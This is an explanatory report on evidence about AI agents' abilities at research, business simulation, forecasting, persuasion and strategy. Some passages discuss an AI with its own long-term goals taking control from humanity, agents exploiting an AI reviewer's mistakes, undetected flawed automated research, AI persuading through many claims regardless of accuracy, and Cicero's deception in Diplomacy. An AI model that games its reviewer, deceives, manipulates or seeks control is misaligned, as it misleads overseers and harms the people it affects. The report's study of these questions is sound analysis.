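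The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

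Even a precise horizon would measure performance on an unusual kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria and answers that a program can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom punish mistakes or limit resources, and concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong, because some paid programming closely resembles METR's tasks. But METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic test does.

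### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested how an AI agent handles research questions when there is no score to improve. They took one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not published, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have changed in character.

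An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to powerful processors. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors reviewed the results on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but this didn't happen. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

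The agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon when they didn't work immediately. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

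Each agent could ask another AI to review its drafts, but the reviewer never accepted one. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it used the whole budget in just over two days. A poor harness therefore probably doesn't explain the results.

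Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Chance can also affect reviews. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. But the decisions here were not borderline, and a confident expert's score of 1 out of 6 is unlikely to be due to luck.

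A bigger weakness is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days and $3,000. The original papers took their authors months. The test therefore shows that the agents fell short of the standard of a leading conference, but not that a person would have met it in the same time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped much, because the agents didn't use the time they had.

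The two tests at Anthropic and in the Kirgis study used the same language model, which makes them worth comparing.

| | Correcting ten known faults | Answering two research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8, with one repeat on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Feedback | A score after about 30 minutes of training | Written reviews of drafts |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for a typical fault | One paper per run |
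| Human comparison | 30 ideas that their authors could not revise | The standard of a leading conference |
| Result | Agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults compared | The original authors rejected both papers |

The tests vary in too many other ways to prove that the score caused the difference in results. For example, Anthropic used five agents per fault and asked only for a method, not for a paper with a new contribution.

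In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried some tasks that require judgement and found that models are weaker at such tasks than at coding, though some abilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

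### Running a vending machine

Money gives a business a clear score, but its owner may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. In early 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and refill the machine. Its score is the value of its cash and stock at the end.

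One person also played for five hours, without preparation, and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, but its worst run ended below the $500 it started with. Only one other model, OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the person on average. All the models had runs that went badly wrong, including one in which a model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A model might misread a delivery date or forget an order, as people do in the beer game, and then fail to recover.

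Those models were obsolete by 2026, and one person playing once can't show how well people do in general. The results are mainly useful for showing that a high average can hide unreliable performance. A shop owner who could choose only once might reasonably prefer a manager who reliably makes $344 to one who averages $1,700 but sometimes stops running the business. However, we don't know how reliable the person would have been.

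### Why agents still fall short

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections largely to the agents' poor judgement about what makes good research and their failure to abandon weak approaches. The Anthropic test suggests that judging research and knowing when to change approach both depend partly on feedback. On two of the ten faults, the agents switched to another kind of training once it scored higher. They could recognise a failing approach when its score fell or stayed flat. Human advice about the direction of research also added nothing in that test, perhaps because the leaderboard already showed which directions were promising.

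The agents in the Kirgis study received plenty of feedback, so missing feedback can't be the whole explanation. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents treated all of them as equally important. To use a written review, an agent has to judge which criticisms are fatal, and these agents lacked that judgement.

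Poor feedback also makes failure harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to check, agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors detect. The flawed research would look convincing and give everyone false confidence. Kirgis and colleagues had reviewers who had spent months on the same question, but a company that gives an agent a new question will have none.

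Others expect the remaining gap to close with time and training. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence for this view. Its games require players to explore and guess the goal, which seemed to be typical human strengths, yet the best AI score rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in about six months. Part of that gain came from letting the model remember its reasoning, which suggests that some apparent failures of intelligence come from how the test is set up.

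Progress may also be speeding up. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. People were still in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure, and that the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3.

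Faster progress on measurable tasks may not carry over to other tasks, because reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in their own field. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. They could try far fewer if a fault appeared only after days of work, and they would have no test for a fault that nobody has yet discovered.

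Records from real work also suggest that skills carry over slowly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that agents complete much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's graph implies. Some difference is to be expected, since the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks. The growth rates are better evidence. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Five months is a short period, though, and Naam has been sceptical about rapid self-improvement since 2014.

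Developers could try to supply the missing score by training agents to satisfy an AI reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues think this might work because their AI reviewers consistently rejected bad drafts. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one or rejected everything. An agent trained this way might also learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes instead of doing better research, an example of Goodhart's law.

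## Forecasting, persuasion and long-range strategy

AI agents may do badly at unscored work only because nobody has yet found a good way to train them for it. But some writers argue that in certain fields even a perfect reasoner would hardly do better than a competent person, because the world is too unpredictable. Their main example is long-range strategy, which is much harder to test than two of their other examples, forecasting and persuasion.

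### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

In late 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI's advantage over people depends on how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can't tell whether a ten-year strategy is good until it has carried out the strategy. They therefore expect AI to become far better than people at engineering, but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive.

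They were answering the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own could take control from humanity. Such an AI would face people who have AI engineers and advisers, so it would need to be better at strategy itself. They imagine two firms that both use AI engineers, one with a human chief executive and the other with an AI. Six claims support their view that the AI wouldn't win easily:

1. Skill matters less as the horizon gets longer. Eventually the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as expecting average weather for the time of year.
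2. People may be able to extract the useful parts of an AI that has long-term goals and use them for short tasks.
3. An AI's performance may be tied to its data and computing power, so it couldn't improve without limit by rewriting its own code.
4. Learning by trial and error gets much harder on long tasks. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of 100-step attempts do.
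5. Developers will train some powerful AI systems on short tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text.
6. Such training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal also helps with the short task.

The argument about ability rests mainly on the claim that skill matters less over long horizons. The point about trial and error also matters, but developers have made progress since 2022. The time horizons METR measures have grown from minutes to hours, still far short of ten years.

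Barak and Edelman support their view with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged only 0.85. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

One reader replied that any other requirement for the job, such as charm or luck, would pull this average down. Suppose boards choose the most suitable man in 1,000, and suitability has a correlation of r with the test score. If both are normally distributed, the chosen men will average 3.37r standard deviations above the mean on the test. An average of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.25, which is modest but not negligible. In the same data, chief executives of larger companies scored higher, from 0.4 at companies with 10 to 24 employees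 to 0.85 at those with at least 250. This evidence cannot show how well a mind far outside the human range would run a company.

### Replies to the essay

Some quantities, such as wealth and technology, are not chaotic over the long term. They have grown for centuries, so a planner can try to accumulate them without predicting each event. Barak answered that a simple rule already captures such trends and that the rest is noise, which affects complicated rules more. Dividing money equally among shares did well against optimised portfolios for a similar reason. But his answer applies better to predicting a trend than to creating one. The simple rule that could have forecast cheaper computers would not have been enough to design their chips.

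The distinction between short and long work is also less clear than the essay suggests. A commenter pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. Much of science and engineering depends on long-term plans like this.

Another reader agreed that elaborate long-term plans are useless, but replied that an AI would therefore choose a simple strategy and rely on better engineering to carry it out. Small advantages at each step can compound into a large one.

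This is probably the strongest reply, though the human chief executive in the thought experiment has AI engineers too. The outcome then depends on whether the person in charge improves the firm's decisions or only delays them. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but that tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once the programs became much stronger. A human leader might still help a firm because customers and investors trust people more, but that would not be an advantage in skill.

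### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial measurement is wrong by δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest that the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon,

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so that their growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 0.1°C and a farmer can tolerate an error of 3°C, the forecast is useful for 9.8 days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

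In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits some abilities, no matter how intelligent the system is. They note that when forecasting more than about ten days ahead, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

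The limit given by the formula applies to people and machines alike, so it doesn't show how large the gap between them is. It rules out machines doing much better than human experts only if the experts are already close to the limit. Weather is the standard example of chaos, yet computers forecast the next few days far better than a person could by looking at the sky.

Readers of Heninger and Johnson also replied that a planner can often steer instead of predicting. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after twenty bounces but can keep it within reach of the flippers. Someone who measures and corrects at intervals of τ faces an error of at most δe^(λτ), however long the process lasts. Unlike the farmer, who can't adjust the weather, a greenhouse owner can adjust the heating. If the temperature inside drifts at the same rate and the owner corrects it to within 0.1°C every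 day, the error never exceeds about 0.14°C.

Steering works only while the planner stays in contact with the system and can act quickly enough. Opponents can also steer, and one reader pointed out that a less intelligent opponent who reacts faster can cancel out a clever intervention. So chaos makes long, branching plans less valuable and quick reactions more valuable, which often favours machines. But quick reactions and better measurements don't help much with decisions like the delivery company's ten-year lease on a depot, which it can't correct every morning.

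### A prediction that evidence can test

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They gave two reasons. They think that much of the error in both fields is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They also argue that people's main weakness is speed, which matters in chess but not in most real work.

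Their prediction allows people some help, and they were thinking especially of trained teams with simple automated tools. They said they weren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

### AI wins a forecasting cup

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants give probabilities and estimates for events over about four months. Entrants score most by staying close to the right answer for longest. Questions in the contest that ended in September 2026 included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

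Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Like most of the best forecasting systems, they use language models from large AI companies and add software that does research and combines forecasts.

The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck can greatly affect the results of a single contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Rankings can also mislead because many people answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 contest, a simpler AI system came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the system ranked 33rd among them too.

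Stories about profits are weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. People hear about this result because it was extreme, which makes it the kind of result that the optimiser's curse would exaggerate.

### Comparisons with the best forecasters

Metaculus has also compared a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. A score below zero means the AI team did worse.

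| Quarter | AI team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on Metaculus's leaderboard in May 2026. The best model was about 16 points behind, and a straight-line projection showed models catching up around June 2027. But the leaderboard tests models with simple instructions. In an autumn 2025 tournament, the five best specialised systems scored 5 to 11 points more per question than simple versions, so the best AI may have been closer to the professionals than the leaderboard suggests.

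The main evidence that AI has caught up comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

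In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least this much 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

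The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about teams in particular.

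Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. In earlier tests, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Someone who copied the price would have ranked near the top, so these questions are a weak test of independent judgement, whether human or machine.

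AI has probably caught up with individual superforecasters on questions settled within months, but nobody has shown that it clearly beats them, and the published contests between teams are more than a year old. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already falsified or soon to be, which is therefore premature for those about forecasting.

The prediction looks worse on a fixed budget. A report from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the AI start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. An organisation with 1,000 questions could afford to use only the AI.

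The results also don't settle whether the remaining error can be reduced. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So it was possible to do much better than ordinary forecasters, even though events are partly random. If superforecasters are near the limit, AI scores should level off close to theirs over the next few years, but if AI keeps improving well past them, Narayanan and Kapoor's reason was wrong.

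### Debaters and canvassers against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics instead.

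| Persuader | Number of people | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | – | about 12.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. Each had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. With the coaching tool, 43 of them could later practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead in that experiment.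 No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate.

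This contradicts part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because speed mattered a great deal in written persuasion. However, people in the experiment lacked tools that the prediction allows. Nobody could copy and paste, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared arguments might have closed some of the gap.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly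 be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar test with a £20 bonus. They argued that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests don't show that AI could persuade someone to do something harmful to themselves. By that standard, their prediction about persuasion is still untested. But their claim that people are close to the limit doesn't hold for ordinary political persuasion by text, where the AI did much better than experts.

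Among 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, usually for about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test face-to-face conversations, or messages from friends and doctors people already trust.

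### From a good forecast to a good strategy

Forecasting contests and persuasion experiments use an agreed scoring method, and the results arrive within minutes or months. Strategists have to decide which questions to ask and which people to persuade, and they may not learn for years whether they were right.

A strategist also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. The delivery company needs to know whether fuel prices will rise, but also what its profit would be if it opened a depot at site A, and what it would be at site B. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in 2026. Better models may close the gap, but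 conditional forecasts are harder to check, because the company opens only one depot and never sees how the other would have done.

Long-range forecasts take even longer to check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which FutureSearch's system estimated the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read websites for about five minutes and answered 7%. Nobody will know before 2040 whether infections have halved, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence of how good the estimate was. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

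The short-term results still matter for strategies that can be revised along the way. A political campaign, for example, can update its forecasts daily and talk to the same voters repeatedly. If AI is better at each round, it may do better over a year without making a one-year plan. This depends on whether repeated conversations build on each other, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

### Direct evidence on strategy

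The best direct evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray each other. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people, who weren't told that one player was an AI. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a program that searched for good moves. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied further games in 2024 and found that it won mainly through its moves, and was less good at deceiving and persuading people.

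Cicero's results in the board game Diplomacy show that AI can compete with people at strategy when several parties have different interests. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Cicero's developers could train it on many simulated games. A government or company can't replay its history to see which alliance would have worked better.

War games are closer to real strategy but harder to score. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models sometimes chose more aggressive actions than the experts did and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Nobody could say whose decisions were better, because a fictional crisis has no real outcome to judge them against.

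To test Barak and Edelman's two firms by running both hundreds of times in a simulated economy, researchers would first have to write down how customers and rivals respond to every decision. The AI chief executive could then practise in the simulator, and running the company would become much more like chess.
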